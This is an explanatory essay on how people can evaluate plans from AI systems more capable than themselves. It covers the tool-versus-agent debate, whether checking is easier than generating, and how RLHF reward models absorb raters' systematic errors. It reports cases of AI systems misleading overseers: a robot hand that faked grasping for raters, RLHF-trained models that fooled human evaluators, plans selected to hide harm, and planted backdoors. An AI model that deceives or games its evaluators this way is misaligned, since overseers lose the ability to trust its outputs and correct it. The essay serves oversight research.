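# Evaluating plans from a system more capable than its evaluators

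## What does it mean to judge a plan from a more capable system?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that plans better than people do can propose actions whose consequences people cannot fully work out. Whoever decides whether to go ahead wants the benefit of the better planning but cannot reproduce the reasoning behind it, and needs some basis for telling a good proposal from a bad one. A programmer faces an everyday version of this problem when she accepts code she could not have written. In extreme cases, the proposal concerns a powerful new technology and nobody could undo a mistake. Much of the early argument was about the narrower question of whether an AI that only gives advice would be safe.

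### A hospital board and the terms of the problem

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system for a way to raise its survival rate, the share of admitted patients who leave alive. The system returns a plan of several hundred pages that would change admission rules, night staffing, drug purchasing and the timing of discharges. The board must accept or reject the plan.

A *plan* is any proposed course of action, from a single design or answer to a long programme with branches that depend on what happens. The *evaluator* is the person, group or model that judges the plan before or during its use, here the board. The *capability gap* is how much better the proposing system is than its evaluator at a given task. The gap can differ between tasks, so the board may be far behind the system on hospital logistics but well ahead of it on what the town will accept.

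The *true value* of the plan is how good its consequences are by the standard the board would endorse if it knew them all. Nobody can determine this just by reading the plan, so evaluators use a *proxy score*, a measurable stand-in for true value such as a rating. The survival rate is also a proxy score, and it can rise even when more patients die. Suppose the hospital admits 1,000 patients a year and 50 of them die, a survival rate of 95 per cent. One clause of the plan sends the 40 most seriously ill patients to a hospital in the next city. If 20 of those 40 would have died at the original hospital, it now admits 960 patients, of whom 30 die, and reports a survival rate of about 96.9 per cent. If the longer journey kills five more of the 40, total deaths rise from 50 to 55.

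The remaining terms describe how a system comes to propose what it does. In machine learning, a *policy* is the model or rule that produces outputs or actions, and training adjusts it to score well. A *reward model* learns from human judgements to predict how people would score an output, and developers use it to score far more outputs than people could read. The *training distribution* is the range of cases, and their frequencies, from which a model's training data came. A plan for running the hospital through an unfamiliar epidemic might lie well outside it. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard a search or training process pushes for a high proxy score. Taking the best of a million drafts applies far more of it than taking the better of two.

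These terms let us separate two difficulties that discussions of AI advice often conflate. First, the board may fail to foresee what the plan will do. It might overlook the journey to the next city, as it could have with a human consultant's plan. Second, the plan may have reached the board *because* it looks good to the board. Suppose the system drafted 10,000 plans, used a reward model to predict the board's rating of each, and submitted the plan with the highest predicted rating. A flaw that the board can see lowers a plan's predicted rating, but a flaw it cannot see does not, and may even raise the rating if it is what increases the survival rate. The submitted plan may therefore hide more harm than one chosen at random, although nothing in the process was aimed at deceiving anyone. A more expert board will foresee more, but the search can still select a plan with flaws that this board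 misses.

### The tool that only displays plans

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that hoped to give a future superhuman AI goals in harmony with human ones and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Karnofsky thought the chance of disaster would exceed 90 per cent even if a hundred highly qualified people had checked the argument for that AI's safety, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct course. He preferred software like Google Maps, which scores several routes, displays the best one, and lets the driver ask for another.

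Karnofsky described tools and agents as differing in one step. Both calculate which action *A* would maximise a parameter *P*, given a data set *D*. An *agent* then executes *A*, while a *tool* summarises the calculation for its user, including what *A* is, which intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and which other actions score well on *P*. Neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to maximise anything in the world, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect trickery in the summary. A tool might misread the question and rank a bad option first, but the user could look at the result and discard it. He also believed that programmers could nearly always replace "execute" with "display", since most software already separates the two, and he complained that writers on AI risk had simply assumed that systems would be agents. Seven years later, Drexler (2019) similarly observed in *Reframing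 Superintelligence* that studies of superintelligence had typically assumed a rational agent that pursues a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Institute, replied that the short English description leaves out the hard parts. No planner can examine every possible action, so the plan it selects depends on the search method as well as on *P*. Displaying the plan is just as hard. A chess program that recommends a pawn move can justify it only with a tree of billions of positions, which explains nothing to the player. If the designers then require an understandable explanation, they have to specify what counts as a successful one. If they reward accurate predictions, a report that tells a patient he will soon die can come true by driving him to despair. If they reward good outcomes instead, a false report can score well as long as acting on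 it produces the outcomes the criterion favors.

Yudkowsky had argued even earlier, in a passage that *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, that a machine which only answers questions must still run a powerful search to find good answers. Karnofsky found this vague, and he had a point about ordinary software, which optimises constantly without working against its users. But a driver can understand a route that such software suggests. One commenter on Karnofsky's critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, saw the problem in big, complicated plans that people follow without really knowing why, and added that most of the benefit of a very capable system would come from plans of that kind. A system administrator in the same discussion said that once a program answers a question reliably, he gives it the power to act with as little human input as possible.

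Karnofsky's scheme relies heavily on the summary, which Stuart Armstrong criticized in *Tools versus agents* (2012). He imagined a tool that is asked to prevent human suffering. If its list read "kill all humans" and then "cure all diseases", anyone could choose correctly. But a real list would contain steps such as running a particular algorithm, funding a certain laboratory, or sending a specific email to a politician. The reader would depend on the tool's own account of where those steps lead, so somebody must decide what makes an account good. If the test is whether people in the future will agree that the summary was good, a plan that rewires people to agree would pass. If the designers write an objective definition but leave something out, such as human autonomy, the search could select a plan that sacrifices it.

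Armstrong concluded that the criteria for summaries take over the role that the goal plays in an agent. The designers cannot choose these criteria by showing people rival summaries and asking which is better, because those people do not know what is being summarized. Practice on toy problems gives no guarantee for plans that change everything, and he thought spot checks would help only somewhat. The hospital board faces a mild version of this problem, because a one-page summary reading "survival rises by almost two percentage points" would be accurate but would leave out the 40 patients.

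Armstrong still rated a tool slightly safer than a free agent. One commenter objected that he had assumed an opaque system, and that operators could inspect a planner whose reasoning people can read. Other commenters drew a distinction that matters more for evaluation. A tool might report the plans that *would* score highest on *P* if somebody carried them out, or it might choose the report whose publication leads to the highest *P*, counting the report's effect on its readers. Winning over the board counts toward a plan's score only under the second rule. Karnofsky plainly had the first rule in mind, and his defence of tools is much stronger under it. To follow that rule, though, designers have to keep readers' reactions out of the score, and a reward model's score is a prediction of those reactions.

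### Why withholding the power to act leaves the problem in place

In a written debate with Yudkowsky in September 2021, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo again raised the idea of a system that makes much better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked what criterion the system uses to select plans, and why it should matter that they pass through a human before affecting the world. A DNA sequence for building a molecular machine has the same effects whether the computer sends it to the laboratory or a person retypes it into an email. On this view, the danger comes from the strength of the search for plans that achieve something, and a person who cannot understand the chosen plan adds little protection by carrying it out himself.

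Ngo had anticipated part of the answer. He said that training a planner through feedback on its plans doesn't ensure that it learns to make really good plans, rather than plans that get really good feedback. Yudkowsky replied that even if that problem were solved, the plans would still steer events towards outcomes that score high on some function, and the human readers would still face the consequences of whatever the function got wrong. He granted that a planner that considered only hypothetical situations might be noticeably less dangerous. But he said it would need a special internal structure, which training might not produce, and anyone could turn it into the dangerous kind by giving it the real world as its next hypothetical.

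The blogger Raemon gives a stronger version of the argument in *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, which paraphrases a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth argues that if all possible plans for curing cancer were ranked by how likely they are to work, most of the plans near the top would involve acquiring resources and power. Most of those plans would acquire power in ways hostile to people, because human values take a lot of information to specify and power-seeking takes little. This would be true of the list before any agent chose from it. Raemon raises two objections to having a researcher inspect the plans and throw out the bad ones. The researcher may not be able to tell which are bad, and may have to read an enormous number before reaching a good one.

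Ngo objected in the comments that the argument keeps the same form if "cure cancer" is replaced with "beat a chess grandmaster" or "take over the galaxy", and that it clearly fails for chess. The argument therefore needs an account of which tasks are hard enough for it to succeed, and the dialogue doesn't include one. This objection seems right, and it would be a stretch to claim that most workable ways of improving a hospital involve seizing power. The case for worrying about the board requires much less, only that a strong search returns plans that score well and that the score leaves things out.

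In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, disagreed about how much protection the human reader adds. Shah reasoned that if people carry out a plan themselves, it can cause a catastrophe only if it is complicated enough that they do not notice where it leads. A system would therefore have to be more intelligent to be dangerous, perhaps by enough that people could get important work out of it first. Yudkowsky saw no significant improvement for plans powerful enough to save the world, and he compared a system whose plans are too weak to have large consequences to a rock.

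The hospital case is closer to Shah's end of the range. A board that carries out the plan over two years has time to ask the neighbouring hospital for its figures and to stop. But Armstrong warns that a search for effective plans favours those that nobody will want to stop until it is too late, because a plan that people would abandon halfway is a poor way to achieve anything. Having people carry out the plan therefore adds some safety, but how much depends on what they can understand, and it shrinks as the capability gap grows.

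### What the board would need to know

Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines the task for a system that pursues limited goals set by its user. The user supplies training cases, answers to queries, instructions and the like, and these must be sufficient for three things:

- The system can identify outcomes in which the task has been fulfilled.
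- It can generate an acceptable plan for reaching some such outcome without bad side effects.
- The user can verify, through further questions, that the plan really is acceptable.

For the hospital, the system must understand that moving dying patients elsewhere does not count as saving them, and it must find a plan that does no comparable damage. The board must also be able to establish that the system has done both. If it can't, the board can have an excellent plan and no good reason to trust it. Arbital requires only an "okay" plan, not the best one. It treats how to build such a system and how to make it accept correction as separate problems.

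Nate Soares, who moderated the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky, has sorted the possible grounds for trust into three rough groups. He asks people to imagine that they are about to launch a very powerful AI and are at least 50 per cent confident that it will do what they need. He then asks what they think they know, and why they think they know it.

Evaluators might trust a plan on any of three grounds. They may have checked the output. A hospital board, for example, may have read the plan and understood its effects well enough that doubts about the system no longer matter. They may instead understand the system's thinking, so that the board knows how the system arrived at the plan and can be sure that getting rid of the sickest patients played no part in it. Or the system may have a record on similar tasks. For instance, it has written plans for forty comparable hospitals, people have found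 and corrected the faults, and this hospital resembles the others. Some proposals combine these grounds, such as using a tool to read a model's internal workings and trusting the tool because it has worked in the past.

Soares expects all three to fail for the most powerful systems. He thinks output checking would fail partly because people cannot assess plans of the necessary scope. A hospital board has an easier case, but it would need different evidence for each ground. To rely on the system's thinking, it would need access to what the system represents about the plan but does not report. To rely on precedent, it would need to know how closely the new case resembles the old ones. Most boards will start with the output because the plan is what they were given. In doing so, they assume that judging a plan takes less skill than devising it.

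## Is checking a plan easier than making one?

For many tasks, checking takes much less skill than doing. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. He adds that a team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but finding out whether the site works is quick. If the hospital's plan is similarly easy to check, the board can leave the planning to the system and check the result itself. Whether it is that easy depends on what the board wants to know, because a quick test can show that a site works without showing whether it leaks its users' passwords.

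### Why a checkable plan might be too weak

Yudkowsky thinks people cannot check the plans that would matter most. His argument spans points 28 to 30 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The list gives reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, would kill everyone.

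Yudkowsky argues that a system smarter than people in some domain examines options that people do not, so they cannot go through the possibilities themselves. The hospital board sees one plan and does not know what else the system considered. The plan's consequences also depend on how the world responds, and people know too little about the world to predict that from reading the plan. Elsewhere in the list, Yudkowsky gives the example of an air conditioner. Someone in the thirteenth century who was shown the correct design would not see why cold air comes out, because the design relies on laws of physics that nobody then knew.

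In point 30, Yudkowsky concludes that people cannot work out all the results of a plan they could not have made themselves, because it relies on something the system has worked out and they have not. If they can foresee every effect of a system's actions, he says, the system is much weaker than they are in that domain. They could not guarantee that they had foreseen every effect even if the plan came from a human of their own intelligence who was trying to fool them. He applies this to what he calls a pivotal act, a single deed large enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. In his view, no output is both powerful enough to do that and safe to use because people have checked it.

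Yudkowsky says at the start of the list that he would accept an AGI that performed such a task with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, so he is not asking for certainty. But point 30 combines two questions that a checker might want to answer, whether the plan achieves its aim and what else it does. People can sometimes confirm that a plan achieves its aim even if they could not have found it themselves, as with the solution to a sudoku. The argument is strong on the second question, because working out what else a plan does is a far bigger job.

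Soares adds that a real plan is less like a story, which can be followed from start to finish, and more like a tree that branches wherever the next step depends on what has happened so far. In his example, the system proposes to build a laboratory, run experiments, think about the results, and use its conclusions to design a protein factory, which will build a machine for making other machines. Nobody can read the later steps because they do not exist yet. Anyone who approves this plan is therefore trusting the system's future reasoning and its notion of a good outcome, rather than relying on a check of its output.

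The hospital's plan could easily have this form. Suppose it tells the system to review the figures every month for 20 months and choose each time among three admission policies. That allows about 3.5 billion (3<sup>20</sup>) possible sequences of choices. The board cannot approve them one by one, but it can rule on each monthly choice as it comes up, making 20 decisions, each about a situation that already exists. Ruling on each step is a good answer to Soares as long as the board can judge a single step and reverse earlier ones. His example probably fails both conditions, since the reader would not understand the experiments and might have no way to recall the machines.

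### The reply from research and engineering

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's list within the month, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts much of the list, including that AI systems will ultimately be "wildly superhuman". But he calls the claim that people could not verify an AI's contributions "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because in practical research and development he finds verification much easier than generation in virtually every domain. He also rejects the idea of a pivotal act. He argues that AI systems can reduce the danger by advancing alignment research or by demonstrating the risk convincingly, and that no single contribution has to be decisive. If he is right about this, evaluators would face many plans of moderate size and would usually have time to correct a mistake about one of them.

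When readers asked for examples of work that is easier to check than to produce, Christiano gave several. A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea that she could not have had. Physicists can confirm that general relativity explains the known phenomena far more easily than they could have invented it. Verifying that someone has built a good quantum computer is much easier than building one. He attached conditions to some other examples. Whoever checks a piece of software should be able to use it, hear clearly what its author did and why, and ask for good tests, and judging a machine learning paper may take an independent replication. In many of his cases, then, the checker can try out the work, but the hospital board can do that only by trying part of the plan on patients.

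Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, built a research strategy on the claim that evaluating work is easier than doing it. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) proposes building a system just capable enough to do alignment research, letting it generate most of the work, and concentrating human effort on evaluating the results. Leike gave the same reason for optimism in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He points out that spectators can tell who is winning a game they could not play well, and that shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build. An employer spends far less effort assessing an employee's work than the employee spends doing it.

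Leike's most relevant example is academic research, where he admits that evaluation is notoriously difficult. A paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write, while four three-hour reviews take 12 hours in total. He reports that when separate committees reviewed the same papers in an experiment, they agreed on 77 per cent of decisions to accept or reject.

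The agreement between the two committees is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 per cent of the time, mostly because both would reject most papers. The real committees agreed more often than that, so their reviews carry real information, but much of the agreement could be chance. Agreement also doesn't show that either committee was right, since two committees with the same blind spot will agree about a paper that exploits it. Leike claims only that checking is easier than making for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

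He also names exceptions. Signing one's own name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognising that the encrypted data contain a dog. Consumers cannot test nutritional supplements without expensive laboratory equipment, and poor products flood the market. In the recorded talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike says the important question is whether the principle fails for the things people want from AI, and he maintains that it holds for alignment research.

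In support of this, Leike argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a human researcher who solved alignment could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again. One reader replied that human proposals may contain honest mistakes, but that nobody is likely to have selected them for looking sound while being unsound. Reviewers who judge human work well may be relying on the researchers' good faith more than they realise. Leike concedes that inputs constructed to defeat the evaluator may be much harder to judge. For example, a malicious system could plant a backdoor, a hidden means of control, in a model just by choosing the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who did not know this was possible would approve the code. He adds that if the code is too dangerous to run before review, rewriting it from scratch could be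 easier than finding the flaw.

### The halting program and the pile of sand

Wentworth (2022), in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, gives a counterexample using computer programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop running. Writing one is trivial, since a single line that prints a word will do, but no algorithm can correctly determine whether every possible program halts. Wentworth thinks people get the impression that verification is easier from mathematical problems whose solutions are easy to verify by definition. If so, the slogan is circular, because it generalizes from problems defined by how easy they are to verify.

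Christiano answered in the comments that the example relies on borderline cases. Suppose the task is to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall. The maker can pour twelve inches. If he pours 6.0000001 inches instead, the checker would need very precise instruments and a philosophical account of what "tall" means to judge the pile, but she can ask him to make it taller. Likewise, if someone submits a program that halts only when it finds a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, she can tell him to try again. An evaluator needs only a supply of clearly good submissions, so she does not have to classify every possible one.

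The hospital board can apply this as a rule by sending back any plan whose effects it cannot follow. The drawback is that some excellent plans are hard to follow. Christiano himself has said that people who refuse every design backed by an inscrutable argument permanently give up a large space of things that an AI could do. This leaves a milder form of Yudkowsky's claim about weak plans, a doubt about how much value remains among the plans that a board can follow.

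Wentworth replied in the same discussion that borderline cases are only one instance of the difficulty. Verification becomes hard when an adversary chooses what to submit, because the checker then has to be right about every possible input. The adversary looks for something that will fool both the test and the person applying it. In the sand example, the adversary delivers a hollow pile that looks twelve inches tall, and it never occurs to the checker to send it back.

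The two then argued over how good a check has to be. Wentworth said that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers do not have to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers under that rule either. He agreed that investigators miss a lot of fraud, but said that a meaningful chance of catching it is what people need to delegate work to AI.

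Suppose a review catches a hidden flaw one time in ten. If a system puts a flaw into each of 20 plans, and the reviews are independent, the reviewers have about an 88 per cent chance of catching at least one, after which they can stop using the system. If there is only one plan, the same review misses its flaw nine times in ten. Christiano's standard therefore suits work that arrives in many pieces, where no single missed flaw would be fatal, while Wentworth's suits a plan where one missed flaw would be.

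In an earlier exchange, Wentworth argued that the odds are bad however skilled the evaluator is. He claimed that, among all possible ten-page documents, far more look like good alignment proposals than both look good and *are* good, because each extra requirement shrinks the set enormously. Another participant illustrated this with numbers. If 2<sup>200</sup> documents would persuade a reviewer and 2<sup>100</sup> of those are correct, a document picked at random from the persuasive ones has a one in 2<sup>100</sup> chance of being correct. Christiano objected that, by the same reasoning, almost everything persuasive that human researchers write would be wrong. That seems a fair objection, since neither people nor AI systems pick documents at random. The count does show that looking convincing is not enough by itself, and that whatever produces the plans must favour correct ones for some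 further reason.

Leike was more cautious in that exchange than his slogan suggests. He thought a strong version of the claim, that people can tell every good proposal from every bad one or at least never accept a bad one, was unlikely to be true. He was more optimistic about people who have an AI to help them find flaws, an approach with its own evidence and problems.

### Claims with a witness and claims about everything

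Complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, helps explain why both sides have convincing examples. It defines a class of yes-or-no questions called *NP*, in which every "yes" has a *witness*, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Does this sudoku have a solution?" is in NP (for grids of any size) because a completed grid is a witness. Most computer scientists believe that for some questions in NP, finding the answer is much harder than checking a witness.

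In the class *co-NP*, every "no" answer has a short witness. One question in this class is "Is this sudoku impossible to complete?" A completed grid shows that the answer is "no", but there may be no short witness when the answer is "yes". Researchers widely believe, though nobody has proved, that some questions in co-NP have no short witnesses for "yes".

The difficulty of checking an answer can depend on what the checker receives. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, describes multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking somebody else to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. One commenter on Wentworth's post asked how hard it is to recognise, without being given the factors, that a number is the product of exactly two primes.

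Suppose a checker must decide whether a number is the product of exactly two primes. The number 8,633 passes because it is 89 × 97, and 9,367 fails because it is 17 × 19 × 29. A checker who has these factors can settle both cases on paper in a minute, but one who has only the two numbers must find the factors first. Nobody knows a practical way to do that at 2,000 digits. Making such a number is easy because the maker starts with the primes, and checking it becomes easy too once the maker hands them over.

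This also limits what the halting example proves. Another commenter objected that Wentworth had given the checker only a program, when a fair comparison would require the writer to supply a proof that the program halts and let the checker reject any proof that is too hard to read. A third pointed out that if the maker has a reliable procedure for producing answers, the checker can always verify an answer by running the procedure again. This works only if the checker has the procedure and knows it is reliable. People evaluating an AI system's plan don't know that the system is reliable. They can, however, ask for the equivalent of the factors, such as the calculations and records behind each claim in the plan.

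For some claims, however, there is nothing equivalent to hand over. If a security researcher says that a program has a flaw, her witness is an input that breaks in, which the programmer can run. A claim that the program has *no* flaw is about every input. A login box that accepts 20 characters from an alphabet of 95 allows about 3.6 × 10<sup>39</sup> inputs, and at a billion tests per second, trying them all would take around 10<sup>23</sup> years. Luu, in *Testing v. informal reasoning*, quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing is very effective at showing the presence of bugs, which leaves open whether a program that passes its tests has any. Luu objects to inferring from this that informal reasoning matters more than testing, and the arithmetic doesn't support that inference, since a person reasoning informally can overlook an input too. A machine-checked proof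 can sometimes cover all the inputs at once, provided that someone has stated exactly what the program must never do.

A plan's side effects follow the same pattern. Anyone who thinks the hospital's plan does harm can point to the clause that sends the 40 most seriously ill patients elsewhere. The board can read the clause and ask the other hospital how such patients fare after the journey. But "this plan has no harmful side effect" is a claim about all the plan's consequences, and it may have no witness that a board could read. A commenter on Wentworth's post similarly placed the claim that a plan contains no hidden world-ending message nearer to co-NP than to NP. He thought recognising the first half of a strategy for taking over the world might be harder still, more like working out who will win a long game. In such a game, as in Soares's tree, each move needs an answer to every possible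 reply.

This is an analogy, because complexity classes apply to precisely stated problems and nobody has stated precisely what would count as harm in the hospital case. Wentworth has said he could not write down a test for which refrigerator best serves his long-term values, let alone carry it out. The analogy still holds in that one example is enough to show that a plan does harm, while no number of harmless consequences shows that it does none.

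The analogy also makes checking a plan look easier than it is. A researcher who has found a security flaw can prove it by attacking a copy of the program, but a person who predicts harm from a plan often cannot prove it without letting the harm happen. If the harm works through some unknown regularity, as the air conditioner does, the board might not understand the explanation even if given one. Christiano grants that this could happen. He lists among the serious difficulties of alignment that an AI might tamper with sensors in ways people could not recognise even after studying its proposed actions for a very long time.

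### Which properties a board can check

The claims that the hospital board might want to check therefore fall in different places.

| Claim about the hospital's plan | What would settle it | Compared with making the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The new night rota stays within the budget | Adding up the plan's own figures | Much easier |
| One clause moves 40 very ill patients elsewhere | Reading the clause beside last year's records | Much easier once somebody points to it |
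| The recorded survival rate will rise | A trial on some wards, or a year's results | Easier, if the trial is safe and the wards are typical |
| No later decision under the plan will do harm | Judging every choice the system might face | Perhaps harder in advance, easier one step at a time |
| The plan causes no extra deaths anywhere | Tracing its effects on everyone it touches | Perhaps harder |

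Wentworth argues that if even one row of such a table lists a property that is both essential to safety and hard for the board to verify, people cannot safely hand over the work, however many other properties they can check. His candidates include whether a system is engaged in strategic deception and whether it builds another AI. Critics reply that he has changed the claim from "verification is easier than generation" to "verification is easy". For example, a chair may have a fault that makes its owner's neck sore years later, but noticing the fault would still have been no harder than building a better chair. The critics are right if the purpose is to save effort. But avoiding a disaster depends on spotting the danger in a plan, and people may fail to do that even when making a safe plan would have been harder.

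The optimists would have to show that dangerous flaws usually have explanations an evaluator can confirm, that someone or something will find those flaws in time, and that the plans a cautious evaluator accepts are still useful enough to justify the effort. The pessimists could point to flaws that stay hard to confirm even after they are explained. Otherwise, they would need to show that important plans can be tried only once and can't be undone, so that a good chance of catching each flaw is not enough.

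In his exchange with Wentworth, Christiano suggested that researchers could collect flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred, and compare that effort with the effort of making the thing being checked. He had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out. Wentworth thought that a shortage of counterexamples was at most very weak evidence, because people would also fail to notice or would dismiss a flaw that is hard to confirm. Christiano replied that researchers could use fields where the truth eventually comes out, such as computer security, where a researcher can show that a program is vulnerable by breaking into it, even if nobody can follow her argument.

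That works for software, but it cannot settle the question for plans whose harm would appear only years later or where nobody was looking. Another reader raised a difficulty that applies even to software. However many problems an AI points out and the programmers fix, they still need some reason to believe that no more fixes are needed.

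## What does a reward model learn from human judgements?

When developers fit a reward model to human judgements, any mistakes in those judgements become part of the data, and the fitting procedure determines how much they affect the model's scores.

### Turning comparisons into scores

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presented a method for tasks where people recognise good behaviour but cannot write down a rule for it. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game and chose the better clip, usually within five seconds. One network learned to predict their choices, while a second, the policy, learned to behave in ways the first predicted they would prefer. The contractors then compared new clips of the policy's behaviour. People judged less than 1 per cent of what the policy did. Developers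 of language models use the same method with pairs of written answers and call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The reward model gives each output a score *r*, and the difference between two scores fixes the predicted chance that a person prefers one to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*<sub>B</sub> − *r*<sub>A</sub>))

If plans A and B have equal scores, the reward model predicts that people will split evenly between them. If A leads by one point, it predicts that 73 per cent of people will choose A, rising to 95 per cent if A leads by three. This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win. Because only the gap between scores matters, adding ten points to every score would not change the predictions. A high score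 therefore means that people would choose this plan over others, but it doesn't show whether any of the plans is worth carrying out.

Maximum likelihood fitting finds the scores under which the recorded choices would have been most probable. Training does this by adjusting the network to minimise the cross-entropy loss. Each comparison adds to the loss the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's choice. A choice assigned 90 per cent adds 0.11, and one assigned 10 per cent adds 2.30. If a rater calls two outputs equally good, the comparison counts half for each.

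Suppose 100 raters compare two plans for the hospital. Plan A contains the clause that sends the 40 most seriously ill patients to another city, on page 212. Plan B moves nobody and promises a smaller rise in the survival rate. Seventy raters choose A. If *p* is the predicted chance of choosing A, the likelihood of this result is proportional to *p*<sup>70</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>30</sup>, which is highest at *p* = 0.7. Solving the formula for the scores gives

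*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub> = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

So the plan with the concealed fault gets the higher score. The 70 votes could arise, for example, if 75 raters miss the clause and nine in ten of them choose A for its better survival rate, while the other 25 notice the clause and only one in ten of them chooses A. If every rater had noticed it, A would have received 10 votes in 100, and the fitted difference would have been about −2.2.

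Hiring more raters of the same kind makes the estimated difference much more precise but does not correct its sign. With 100 raters, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.42 to 1.27. With 10,000, it runs from 0.80 to 0.89.

### Why noise matters less than a shared mistake

Raters also make careless mistakes, and the method handles these fairly well. Suppose that everybody notices the clause, so 90 per cent prefer Plan B, but one vote in five is recorded for the wrong plan by accident. Plan B still gets 74 per cent of the recorded votes. Its lead shrinks from 2.2 points to about 1.0, but the plans are still ranked in the right order, and more votes make that ranking more certain.

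Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless raters by assuming a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random. In the hospital example, this correction makes the problem slightly worse. If a tenth of the votes are random, the remaining raters must favour Plan A even more strongly than 70 to 30, so the fitted difference rises from 0.85 to about 0.96. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, uses the same kind of model. It acknowledges that the model assumes the teacher errs at random and has no information about systematic bias, which could lead to poor inferences about the teacher's preferences.

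Yudkowsky argues in point 20 of his list for MIRI that a model learning accurately from human ratings will learn a distorted description of what people want. Raters make regular errors that someone could describe briefly and predict. The best explanation of their ratings therefore includes those errors, and correctly predicts the higher scores raters will give in cases that trigger them.

A reward model that scored the two plans as fully informed raters would, giving plan A a 10 per cent chance of being preferred, would have an average loss of 1.64 on the votes actually cast. The model that predicts 70 per cent for A has a loss of 0.61. Training moves the network towards the second model's scores because the loss is calculated only from the votes.

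A reward model can also learn to score plans on features that have nothing to do with their consequences. Two versions of Plan A might be identical except that one states the transfer clause in its opening summary and the other leaves it on page 212. Raters will prefer the second because fewer of them will notice the clause. A reward model that can detect where the clause appears will predict this preference and score the second version higher, although both versions would have the same effect on patients.

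Yudkowsky's point concerns the best predictor, and actual reward models predict less well. If raters make an error rarely, or for reasons that leave no trace in the text, the error acts as noise in training and may partly average out. A crude reward model that could not distinguish page 1 from page 212 would give both versions the same score, and in that respect it would be closer to true value than a better predictor. Developers cannot count on this, and they usually try to make reward models more accurate.

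Even when errors are this predictable, developers cannot subtract them using the comparisons alone. A vote of 70 to 30 could occur because most raters missed the clause, or because they read it and thought a higher survival rate was worth it. To tell which, developers need more information than the votes provide, for example from pointing out the clause and asking again.

### A robot hand and two reading tests

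The method can work better than a hand-written scoring rule. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an account of the same work for a general audience, describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons that a person made in less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing their own scoring rule, which produced a less elegant backflip.

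The same account describes a failure that writers on AI safety have often cited. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to the human raters to be grasping it. The raters approved, which trained the robot to do it again. The researchers fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that raters could judge depth. That worked because the researchers knew which fact the raters were missing and had a way to show it to them. For the hospital board, the other hospital's death records would provide the missing information, but only if someone thought to ask for them.

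In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in language models, using tasks with known answers. In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second task, a model wrote short programs. Ten students with experience of the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write tests and run the code. The evaluators earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

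The researchers trained the question-answering model once with a reward model built from people's ratings of similar arguments, and once with a general reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots. For programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest available tests, because a pilot study had found that people relied on a few simple tests of their own.

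| What the training rewarded | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions: Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs: two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

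Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first row, the evaluators were wrong more often after training than if they had guessed at random. They were still trying, since they spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds) than on earlier ones (540 seconds). When Wen and colleagues trained the models on actual correctness, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs fooled people far less often.

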